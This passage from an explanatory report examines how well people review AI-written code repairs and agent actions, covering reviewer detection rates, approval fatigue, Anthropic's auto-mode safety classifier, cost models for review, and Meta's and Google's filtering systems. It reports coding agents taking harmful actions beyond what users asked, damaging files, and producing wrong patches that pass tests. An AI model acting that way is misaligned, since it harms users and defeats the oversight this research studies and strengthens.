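Other differences may make today's patches harder to judge. The older tools made small edits, some of them crude. One of the low-quality patches in the 2014 experiment deleted the faulty block of code, and people who saw it did no worse than the control group, perhaps because it looked suspicious. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues that a human programmer's mistake often stands out to a colleague who thinks differently, while a language model produces whatever is most likely to come next, so even its faulty code looks plausible. The essay doesn't measure this effect, but the sensible-looking loop limits that coding agents wrote for PDFBox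 are consistent with it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment with patches from a current model and reviewers who maintain the code. The best available estimate is that people catch roughly a third of misleading patches, since 13 of the 40 attempts ended in something other than a wrong fix that passed the tests. The rate for maintainers could be much higher or lower.

### Does a label make reviewers more careful?

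Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code might prompt them to read it more carefully. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four short Python files, presented as pull requests, while a device tracked their eye movements. Human developers had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. They rotated the labels so that the same passage was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others.

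The label made people look at the code for longer. It added about 5 seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, on a more complex passage of 25 lines. People spent little or no extra time on very short passages. The label had no effect on the length of the jumps the eye makes between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had read it in the same way and only taken longer.

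The experiment does not show whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they chose not to assess whether participants found them. They mention an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. The extra time may therefore have helped, but people who spot a bug naturally keep looking at it, so the longer looks in that study may have resulted from finding the bugs.

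Twelve of the 32 also said that the label changed what they looked for. Those who trusted language models checked style and consistency, while those who distrusted them checked the logic. In a 2020 experiment that Khojah and colleagues cite, reviewers who believed that a machine had written a patch moved their gaze from the code to the tests. When a repair has already passed those tests, reading them is useful only if the reviewer is looking for what the tests don't cover.

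A much larger experiment tested a similar label. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code, each with a note stating whether its author had used AI. This disclosure had no detectable effect on their ratings or on how many comments they left, but they gave identical code lower marks for quality, readability and security when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work.

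Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code, which may explain why the note didn't make them more wary. The note also named a human author, who remained responsible for the code. An older study that Butler and colleagues cite found that engineers rejected patches more often when they were labeled as entirely machine-written. Butler and colleagues measured ratings and comments rather than faults found, but some engineers left no comments even on the three pieces, out of four, that contained planted bugs. The researchers therefore began requiring at least one comment partway through the study.

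### Choosing a repair by reading a log

Even attentive reading has limits. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied a different kind of repair, in which someone replaces one action in an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and the agent then continues by itself. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, working in a text simulation of household chores. For each of 60 failed attempts, one person read the log and chose a replacement action from a list of candidates at three points in it.

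Liao and Liang scored each choice by its net gain, meaning how much it raised the agent's probability of success compared with keeping the original action. They estimated this from repeated runs of the agent:

| How the repair was chosen | Net gain |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.12 |
| One person reading the log | 0.34 |
| Running the agent once per candidate, with randomness switched off | 0.69 |
| Running the agent five times per candidate, under its normal settings | 0.82 |

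The reader did better than chance but achieved less than half of what the agent's own trial runs did. In 44 of the 60 cases, the reader noted that the log didn't contain enough information. It doesn't show what is inside a closed cupboard, for instance, and a good replacement also depends on what this particular agent will do next. The average gain was 0.66 in the 27 cases where the reader happened to pick the action that a planning program with full knowledge of the house would have taken, and 0.07 in the other 33.

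Liao and Liang call this result exploratory. The only annotator was a co-author new to the simulation, so another reader might have done much better or worse. A patch reviewer usually has more information, because source code describes a program's behavior far more completely than a log describes an agent's next move. But when a patch's effect depends on data or timing that the code doesn't show, running the program is likely to reveal more than another careful reading.

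### Why people miss faults

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search and judgement. To check a patch properly, a reviewer has to work out what was wrong with the code, which can take almost as much effort as fixing it. When a finished patch comes with passing tests, the reviewer can accept it without doing that work. In the earlier online shop example, a reviewer who sees that the return-zero patch has stopped the crash may never ask what the checkout does next.

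The students in the 2024 experiment didn't know that a program had written some of their patches, and they did about as well with the developers' fixes as with the tools' correct patches. The patches presumably appealed to the students more as ready answers that passed the tests than because of any particular trust in machines.

The bias can also make people overlook whatever the machine didn't flag. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without a review already written by a language model. Those given a review concentrated on the places it flagged. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), they found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. A model-written summary attached to a patch could narrow a reviewer's attention in the same way.

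A loss of vigilance is a decline in how well people detect rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, starting with radar operators who missed signals late in a watch. Watching takes continuous effort but rarely produces anything to react to, so attention drifts. Reviewing model-written code may be especially tiring. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) felt "more drained than I'd be after twice as long actually writing code". Others in the collection said they have to reconstruct what the code is meant to do, because no human author formed an intention they could ask about. These are opinions, though, and nobody measured how quickly the reviewers' detection declined.

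People who have to approve many mostly harmless actions pay less attention over time, a decline called approval fatigue. Someone who has said yes to the last 60 requests starts to answer the next one before reading it, out of habit as well as tiredness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust in the tool.

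Rare faults are harder to catch, even for a fully alert reviewer. Suppose a patch contains an odd-looking line that is three times as common in wrong patches as in correct ones. If 40% of the patches in the queue are wrong, the line raises the probability that this patch is wrong to 67%, and the reviewer will surely investigate. If only 2% are wrong, the line raises it to about 6%, and a sensible reviewer with other work may well ignore it. People also learn from experience how long to search before giving up, so a reviewer who found nothing in the last hundred patches will probably stop sooner on the next.

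A reviewer's detection rate is therefore likely to fall as the repair tool improves, even if the reviewer is as skilled and rested as before. Any estimate of whether review is worthwhile has to allow for this, because a rate measured on a queue full of bad patches will be too high for a queue of mostly good ones.

### Anthropic's test of manual approval

The largest experiment on human approval of an agent's work comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its agent, Claude Code, used to ask for the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing this default with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that judges each action) allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

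Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

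The testers added little to the classifier. They blocked only six commands that it had let through, while it blocked 800 that they had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. The difference may reflect approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If fatigue did cause the difference, it still explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw early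 in a session.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, so this experiment alone can't rule out that the classifier scored well by blocking nearly everything. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier stopped only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff.

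The same post reports a harder test of the classifier, using 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. In August, it still recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

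Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

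Review sometimes fails because prompts are too frequent or give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to run without asking. The paper attributes this to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise have faced per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run.

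People judge actions better when the prompt is clear and bad actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Based on the published counts, people who decided on each action individually blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54%.

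A third group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action). They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only around 40% of the overreach, less than either of the other groups. Most of their rules were "ask", and when the agent asked, they approved most of the overreach. Seeing fewer prompts did not by itself make people more careful with each one.

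Yan's participants did more than four times as well as Anthropic's testers. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but the gap is consistent with people missing more faults when faults are rare. In Yan's study, 7 of 18 actions were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw only one bad prompt per session.

### Commands, plans and patches

The 13.6% is not an estimate of how many wrong patches a reviewer would catch, because approving a command is a different task from reviewing a repair. A permission prompt interrupts someone who is busy with something else. That person usually decides in seconds whether to let a single line run, and mainly considers whether it will do damage. A patch reviewer has set aside time to read the whole change and must decide whether it is correct. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a project can usually undo a bad patch but may not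 be able to recover a deleted database.

The experiment is more relevant when a repair tool asks a developer to confirm each small edit, as CodeMender does by default. It may also apply to a reviewer with a long queue of short, mostly correct patches, who could fall into the same habit of approving without reading. Nobody has tested how quickly that happens with patches.

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. This suggests that people who approve almost every command still don't approve everything they are shown.

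Nobody knows how many of the commands or plans deserved rejection, so neither figure measures how often people catch bad proposals, and the two together don't show that people review plans well and commands badly. If almost all the commands were harmless, approving 97% of them could be about right. A rejected plan may have contained a mistake, or the user may have thought of something better on reading it. Some of the 39% probably involved ambiguous requests.

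Plans and commands also differ in several ways. Plans come up less often, at a natural pause, and give the user more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that plans and previews of file changes are agents' most informative requests, while most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. Any of these differences could explain the gap. To find out which matters, researchers would have to insert known mistakes into both plans and commands and count how many users catch. For repairs, the contrast is a reason to try asking people about the plan, but it doesn't prove that they would catch more wrong repairs that way.

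### What experienced users do

If approving every step works badly, people might be expected to abandon it as they gain experience, and many do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

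Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures also fit less flattering explanations. An agent that doesn't stop for permission runs longer at a stretch, which leaves more time to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have been more relaxed about approvals from the start.

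Users interrupt agents for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. A higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users are still paying some attention, but it doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes they notice.

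## When is a review worth its cost?

A review is worthwhile when it is uncertain whether a repair is correct and the reviewer is good at telling correct repairs from faulty ones. It is better to apply a repair without review if it is very likely to be correct, and to drop it if it is very likely to be wrong. The range between these, where review is worthwhile, shrinks quickly when reviewers miss faults.

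### The cost of each choice

A team with a candidate repair can apply it, discard it or have someone review it. The cheapest choice depends on six quantities. The values here are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the repair is wrong | varies |
| *C* | Harm from applying a wrong repair | $2,000 |
| *V* | Loss from dropping a correct repair | $500 |
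| *r* | Cost of one review | $40 |
| *d* | Detection rate (share of wrong repairs the reviewer stops) | 70% or 20% |
| *f* | False rejection rate (share of correct repairs the reviewer turns down) | 10% |

Applying a repair unseen costs nothing if it is correct and *C* if it is wrong, so the expected cost, meaning the average over many such repairs, is *pC*. Discarding it costs *V* if it was correct and nothing if it was wrong, since a wrong repair wouldn't have helped anyway. That gives (1 − *p*)*V*. A review always costs *r*. In addition, the reviewer misses some wrong repairs, which then do their harm, and turns down some correct ones. The expected cost of reviewing is therefore

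*r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*C* + (1 − *p*)*fV*.

| Chance the repair is wrong | Apply | Discard | Review, *d* = 70% | Review, *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40 | $490 | $101 | $121 |
| 10% | $200 | $450 | $145 | $245 |
| 20% | $400 | $400 | $200 | $400 |
| 30% | $600 | $350 | $255 | $555 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $250 | $365 | $865 |

With a reviewer who catches 70% of wrong repairs, review is the cheapest choice when *p* is between about 6% and 39%. With one who catches 20%, review never costs less than both alternatives, and it matches them only at *p* = 20%, where all three choices cost $400.

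The two boundaries come from setting the costs equal. Review is cheaper than applying when *p* is above (*r* + *fV*)/(*dC* + *fV*). It is cheaper than discarding when *p* is below ((1 − *f*)*V* − *r*)/((1 − *d*)*C* + (1 − *f*)*V*). There is room between them only if

*r* < (*d* − *f*) × *CV*/(*C* + *V*).

The fraction on the right, here $400, is the expected cost at the point where applying and discarding are equally bad. The difference *d* − *f* measures how well the reviewer tells wrong repairs from correct ones. A reviewer who rejects half of all repairs at random stops half of the wrong ones but also half of the correct ones, so *d* and *f* are equal and the review is worth nothing.

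The students in the 2024 patch experiment caught about a third of the misleading patches. At that rate, with the other values unchanged, review pays only when *p* is between about 13% and 23%. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of faults as faults become rarer. When 10% of repairs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 70% of them saves $55 per repair. If the reviewer catches only 30%, the total cost with review is $225 per repair, $25 more than applying the repair unseen.

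The calculation leaves out the benefit of editing. A reviewer who corrects a wrong repair instead of rejecting it also recovers some of *V*, so review can be worthwhile in more cases if the editing is quick.

### The reject option and the value of information

In pattern recognition, a program has a reject option if it can decline to classify a case and pass it to a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best rule for using this option, which is to decline whenever the probability of the likeliest answer falls below a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for yes-or-no questions. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for declining, the program should decline when the probability of "yes" is between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, it answers only when the probability of "yes"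 or "no" is above 80%.

The expected-cost rule for repairs becomes Chow's rule if both kinds of mistake cost the same and the reviewer is always right. With the dollar amounts above and a perfect reviewer, review would be worth its cost for any *p* between 2% and 92%. Reviewers' mistakes alone narrow that range to 6% to 39%, so a team that treats its reviewers as perfect will send them far too many repairs.

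The value of information is a more general idea from decision theory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that can question their users. The value of an answer is the expected result of the best action after hearing it, minus the expected result of the best action available now. The agent should ask only if this value exceeds the cost of asking. For a repair with *p* at 20%, the best choice without review costs $400, and the mistakes left after a review (at 70% detection) cost $160. The review is therefore worth $240, which exceeds its $40 cost.

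A review has no value if it can't change the decision. Suppose *p* is 2% and the reviewer rejects the repair. Most rejections at that level are false alarms, and the chance that the repair is wrong rises only to 12.5%. Because this is below 20%, applying the repair is still better than discarding it. The team would be right to apply the repair whatever the reviewer decides, so it has no reason to ask for a review.

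A fixed confidence threshold also ignores how much is at stake. Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing an animal-guessing game, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnoses worth 10. When each question deducted 0.01 points, their method scored 14.14, and the best confidence threshold they could find scored 11.49. Similarly, a team that reviews every repair below 90% confidence applies the same standard to a misspelt label and a payment bug.

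Requesting a specific piece of information from a person may be more useful than handing over the whole case. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a program has a patient's vital signs and a doctor knows the patient's history. If the program passes the case on, the doctor decides from the history alone. The decision may be better if the program requests the history and combines it with the vital signs. Similarly, a developer might tell a repair tool whether a certain list can ever be empty, without reviewing the patch.

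### Guided Data Repair

*Guided Data Repair* (Yakout, Elmagarmid and colleagues, 2011) describes a database repair system built around the value of information. Its example is a table of customer addresses. One rule assigns ZIP code 46360 to Michigan City, Indiana, and another assigns 46391 to Westville. The record for a customer named Tom combines Westville with 46360, so the city or the ZIP code must be wrong, but the rules don't show which. The system can propose changing the city to Michigan City or the ZIP code to 46391.

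It then groups proposals that would put the same value in the same field. The records for Tom, Jeff and Rick all list the city as Westville with the ZIP code 46360, so the proposals to change their city to Michigan City form one group. A person can check such a group faster than three unrelated changes.

Next, the system ranks the groups by the expected gain from asking the user about them:

gain = sum over rules of *w* × [sum over updates of *q* × (violations removed ÷ records that would then satisfy the rule)].

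Here *w* is the weight of a rule, and *q* is the chance that an update is correct (1 − *p* in the earlier notation). Yakout and colleagues set *w* to the share of records the rule covers. Before the user gives any answers, *q* depends on how similar the old and new values are. Four of the eight records in the example have ZIP code 46360, so *w* is 0.5, and all four break the rule. Each proposed update would reduce the violations from four to three and leave one record that satisfies the rule, so its ratio is 1. If *q* is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for the three updates, the gain is 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 1.05.

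The user picks a group near the top of the list. For each update, the user can confirm it, reject it, keep the existing value or type a different one. Ten decision trees per field, trained on the answers so far, predict the user's decisions on the rest. The system first shows the updates where the trees' predictions differ most, because those answers improve the predictions most. The trees may learn that records from one source usually have the wrong city but the right ZIP code. Once the predictions look good enough, the user can have the system apply them to the rest of the group. The system then makes the changes, checks the rules again and ranks the groups again, because one correction can create a new conflict or make another proposal obsolete.

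The gain formula favours updates that are probably right, while the expected-cost rule reserves review for doubtful repairs. They differ because the formula compares asking a reviewer with leaving the data unchanged, so the corrections most likely to be right have the highest expected gain. The system puts doubtful updates first only within a group. It also requires fewer answers for groups with a high expected gain, since most of their updates should need no checking.

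Yakout and colleagues tested Guided Data Repair on two datasets of roughly 20,000 records each. One contained emergency-room visits from 74 hospitals, which they had corrected by hand to get the right answers. The other contained public data on people's work and income, to which they added random errors. They measured effort as the number of updates checked divided by the initial number of faulty records. The hospital data gained about 90% of the possible improvement in quality at 20% effort, and the other dataset gained about 94% at 30%. Each took around 1,000 checks. A fully automatic method improved the hospital data only as much as Guided Data Repair did at about 10% effort.

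The last few per cent take much more review. A version without the learned model reached 100%, but only after the user had checked every update. With the model, the data may never reach 100%, because the model makes mistakes. The model's corrections were also less accurate on the work and income data, where the random errors followed fewer patterns.

These results are probably better than a real user would achieve. Yakout and colleagues simulated the user by supplying the correct answers, which means a detection rate of 100% and no false rejections. Their quality measure reflects how well the data satisfies the rules, not how much harm the remaining errors do.

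### When the estimates are poor

Estimates of *p* are imperfect, but the rule doesn't require a precise figure. At 70% detection, a repair goes to review whether *p* is 15% or 30%. An error in the estimate matters when it changes what the team does with a repair. If a tool estimates 3% for repairs that are wrong 15% of the time, the team will apply them without review at an expected cost of $300 each, instead of about $170 with review.

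*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. A software team could similarly set a stricter threshold for types of fault where its tool has been overconfident.

To find out where the tool is overconfident, the team needs to know how unreviewed repairs turned out. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn from human feedback only on the cases they pass to a person. Similarly, a team that reviews only doubtful repairs doesn't learn how often the confident ones were wrong. By the formula, auditing a small random sample of the confident repairs isn't worth it, but it shows whether the estimates of *p* are accurate.

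### Unequal and irreversible harm

Using one value of *C* for all repairs would be misleading, because the harm depends partly on how long a mistake lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose the online shop releases each repair to a tenth of its customers first and can withdraw it within minutes, and that this cuts *C* from $2,000 to $200. Applying a repair unseen is then the cheapest choice until *p* reaches 47%. At *p* = 20%, applying the repair costs $40 and reviewing it costs $92, so an easy way to undo mistakes can replace a review.

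Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, recommended designing software so that its wrong guesses do little harm. His example was LookOut, a scheduling assistant that estimated the probability that an email called for an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, opened the calendar if it was above a second, higher threshold, and asked the user if it was in between. When it couldn't work out the exact day, it showed the whole week, which the user could easily correct.

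Some harm is permanent, however. Withdrawing a patch restores the old code but doesn't recover leaked customer data. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $2,000, but the larger loss could bankrupt the shop. For harm of that kind, the team should cap the probability it will accept instead of comparing expected costs. Discarding a repair is usually easier to reverse, because the team can come back to it later. In that case, *V* is only the cost of the delay.

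Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, testing first and doing neither. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis must be before treatment is worthwhile. Calculations based on the harms put the threshold at around 2–3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. This may be because doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. Developers may likewise worry more about approving a bad patch than about leaving a bug in place, which would lead them to review or discard too many patches.

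Urgency has the opposite effect. When doctors judged hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis outside the brain, their decisions implied a threshold of 3.4% for unstable hospital patients, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Suppose attackers are already exploiting a software flaw, so discarding a correct patch would cost $20,000. Applying the patch without review is the cheapest choice until *p* reaches 60%, because a reviewer might reject a patch that works.

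*The threshold model revisited* reports that doctors rarely use such models at the bedside, although charts that simplify the calculation have existed for more than two decades. Reviewers are unlikely to do the calculation for each patch either, so a team that wants to follow the rule would have to build it into the software that routes repairs.

### Repairs that fail together

The rule treats every repair separately, but a model's mistake about a library may recur in a hundred patches. Suppose each of 100 patches has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, around five patches will be wrong. If all the patches rest on one assumption, there is a 5% chance that all of them are wrong. The expected cost of applying them without review is $10,000 either way, provided the harms add up. But a hundred failures at once may do much more damage than the same failures would separately,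 for example if they take down both a service and its backup.

Shared mistakes also make a single review more valuable. At *p* = 5%, reviewing each patch separately would cost $11,750, more than applying them all without review. But if the patches are either all correct or all wrong, the team can review one and treat the rest the same way, at an expected cost of $7,790. Guided Data Repair benefits from such patterns when it learns from reviewers' answers, although its gain formula treats updates as independent. Yakout and colleagues made that simplification because the full calculation was infeasible.

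Reviewers and tests can also miss the same mistakes, such as those that appear only with unusual inputs. Reviewers' detection rate will then be lower for patches that have passed the tests than for patches in general, and the formula should use the lower rate.

### A fixed amount of reviewer time

If a reviewer has time for only ten repairs a day and fifty fall between the thresholds, the team has to rank them by how much a review would save. With the values above and 70% detection, a review saves $55 at *p* = 10%, $200 at 20% and $95 at 30%, so the repair at 20% goes first. If some reviews take longer, the team should rank by savings per minute. For the repairs that aren't reviewed, the team should choose the cheaper of the other two actions.

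*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves that a ranking of this kind is optimal for a given set of cases and a fixed budget. The ranking orders cases by how much worse the machine would do than the person, and the top cases go to the person until the budget runs out. This has the same effect as raising the price of a review until the queue fits the budget. If reviewer time is so scarce that each review effectively costs $140 instead of $40, the range in which a review is worth its cost narrows from 6–39% to about 13–30%.

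A limit on reviews is easier to set than a value for *C*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) restricts how often a program may decline to answer, because the costs that Chow's rule needs are usually unknown.

Meta ranks code changes by risk to decide which ones need human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that automatically approves low-risk changes, many of them routine maintenance such as deleting unused code. A model scores each change for the risk of causing an incident. AI-written changes from sources with a good record can go live without human review if they score in the safest 50% and pass the other checks, which include a review by a language model. For most other AI sources, the limit is the safest 20%.

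Other safeguards address the weaknesses of a simple threshold. RADAR evaluates each set of instructions given to Meta's coding agent by its record over the previous 60 days, and a single incident disqualifies it. Daily caps limit how many changes one set can make. Approved changes go live after a delay, so a person can still stop them. A person always reviews changes to code covered by financial reporting law.

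By May 2026 RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 live. The changes it put live caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR selects the safest changes, which would have caused fewer incidents under any kind of review, so the comparison doesn't show that automatic review works as well as human review. Adams and colleagues also report no loss of safety when Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but they don't give separate incident rates for before and after. Because the limit is a percentile, if all changes become riskier, the safest half does too, and the same share still goes live without human review.

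When cases arrive over time, even a good ranking can put them in the wrong order. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that need answers from one person but can also search for the answers themselves. In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If only these two tasks are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task. No score calculated for each task separately can produce both orders. In this example, the wrong order causes a loss of under 1% with two tasks and about 4% with three, so a simple ranking may still be good enough.

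### Questions about intent

In the online shop, one patch handles an empty cart by showing an error message and another by deactivating the checkout button. Suppose both work, but the owner wants only one of them, and either is equally likely to be the one. Each patch then has a 50% chance of being wrong, so with the earlier values the rule would discard both, although one of them is right.

The missing fact is the owner's preference, which the code doesn't contain, so a better estimate of *p* doesn't help. A careful reviewer who doesn't know that preference doesn't help either. They are as likely to reject the patch the owner wants as the other one, so *d* equals *f* and the review is worthless.

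Whether to ask the owner depends on the stakes. If the wrong choice would cost $300 in lost orders, choosing blindly costs $150 on average, so a question that takes $10 of the owner's time is worth asking. If the wrong choice would cost only $10, the team should just pick one. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses the same principle to test whether agents ask good questions. It values each hidden fact by how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if the fact stayed unknown, and includes facts that don't affect the plan as controls.

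Vague requests often leave an agent unsure what the person wants. *Project Prometheus* (2026), a paper on program repair, gives the example of an instruction to handle edge cases for dates, where the agent has to guess whether the code should return nothing, raise an error or use a default date. Some answers are already in the project's tests or past discussions, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the agent can look there before interrupting anyone. Other answers have to come from a person. In one of their examples, an agent building a checkout has to ask whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

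Agents can also learn to ask fewer questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that were relevant to a software task and that the user could answer. The model did about as well as GPT-5 on underspecified tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

### Should people review everything when the stakes are high?

There is a good case for having a person review every repair to payment systems, medical records or security code. The estimates of *p* and *C* are least reliable for rare disasters, because teams have seen few of them. A reviewer may also notice a danger that nobody thought to include in the calculation. When the data is very critical, Yakout and colleagues recommend the version of their system in which a person verifies every update. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among engineers, a benefit that is not included in the formula.

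The main objection is that requiring a review doesn't make it effective. Suppose a wrong repair would do $100,000 of harm, the other values stay the same and *p* is 10%. With a reviewer who catches 70% of faults, the expected cost of reviewing is about $3,100, compared with $450 for discarding the repair. In that case, the team should drop the repair or find stronger evidence that it is correct, such as a formal proof or a much more thorough test. Even when *p* is 1%, the better choice depends on the reviewer. Discarding the repair has an expected cost of $495, while reviewing it costs $390 if the reviewer catches 70% of faults and $590 if the reviewer catches 50%.

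Reviewing every change may also make reviewers miss more faults, because most of the queue would be harmless changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. If reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the flagged changes, they stop 42% of the incident-causing changes. Reviewing every change would do better only if reviewers still caught more than 42% of the faults in a queue ten times as long.

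This objection is strongest when there are many repairs and most are routine. It is weaker for a small payments module with two patches a month, where a reviewer can give each one proper attention. If a mistake there would be permanent, a low estimate of *p* is a poor reason to skip the review. When there are more critical repairs, the team can apply only those a person has reviewed, and use the risk score to decide which to review and which to discard.

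## Can the system tell which repairs need a person?

The system can only partly tell which repairs need a person. Current filters remove many bad repairs before anyone has to read them, but they also discard many good ones. They are worst at catching mistakes that a model makes confidently and a second model also makes. To learn how many of those mistakes get through, a team has to check a random sample of unflagged repairs.

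### Google's two-stage filter

Developers must review the patches from Google's internal repair agent, and most of the agent's attempts fail. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters that reduce the time developers waste reading failed patches. Bug abstention determines whether the agent should attempt a bug, and patch validation determines which finished patches a developer sees.

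The abstention filter judges each bug only from its report. A small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives the report's title and description, a list of the agent's tools and its limit of 25 steps, and must answer "success" or "failure". The filter's score is the probability that the model assigns to "success" as its next word. If the score is below 0.5, the agent doesn't attempt the bug. The prompt also includes five guidelines that the researchers wrote after reading 50 other reports. The guidelines favour reports that describe the problem clearly and point to the faulty code, and bugs that probably need only a small change.

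Validation first checks that the patched program builds, that the tests depending directly on the changed files pass, and that the last test the agent ran did not fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also drives the repair agent, then writes a fix specification, a description of what a correct repair should do. It is given the bug report and the original version of the files the patch changed, but not the developers' own fix. In a separate call, the model compares the patch and its test results with this specification and returns a yes-or-no verdict, an explanation and a score. The score is zero for a "no"; for a "yes", it is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (word fragments) of its response. Developers can see every patch with a "yes", or only those scoring in the top quarter or top tenth.

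Cambronero and colleagues measure the result by filtered success, the success rate among the bugs and patches that remain. If *n* patches for a bug remain and *c* of them are correct, a developer who looks at one at random finds a correct one with probability *c*/*n*. For a developer who looks at *k* patches, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (ways to choose *k* wrong patches ÷ ways to choose any *k* patches).

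If ten patches are left and three of them are correct, the chance that a random pick includes a correct patch is 30% for one patch and 53% for two. The metric averages this chance over all bugs that still have a patch.

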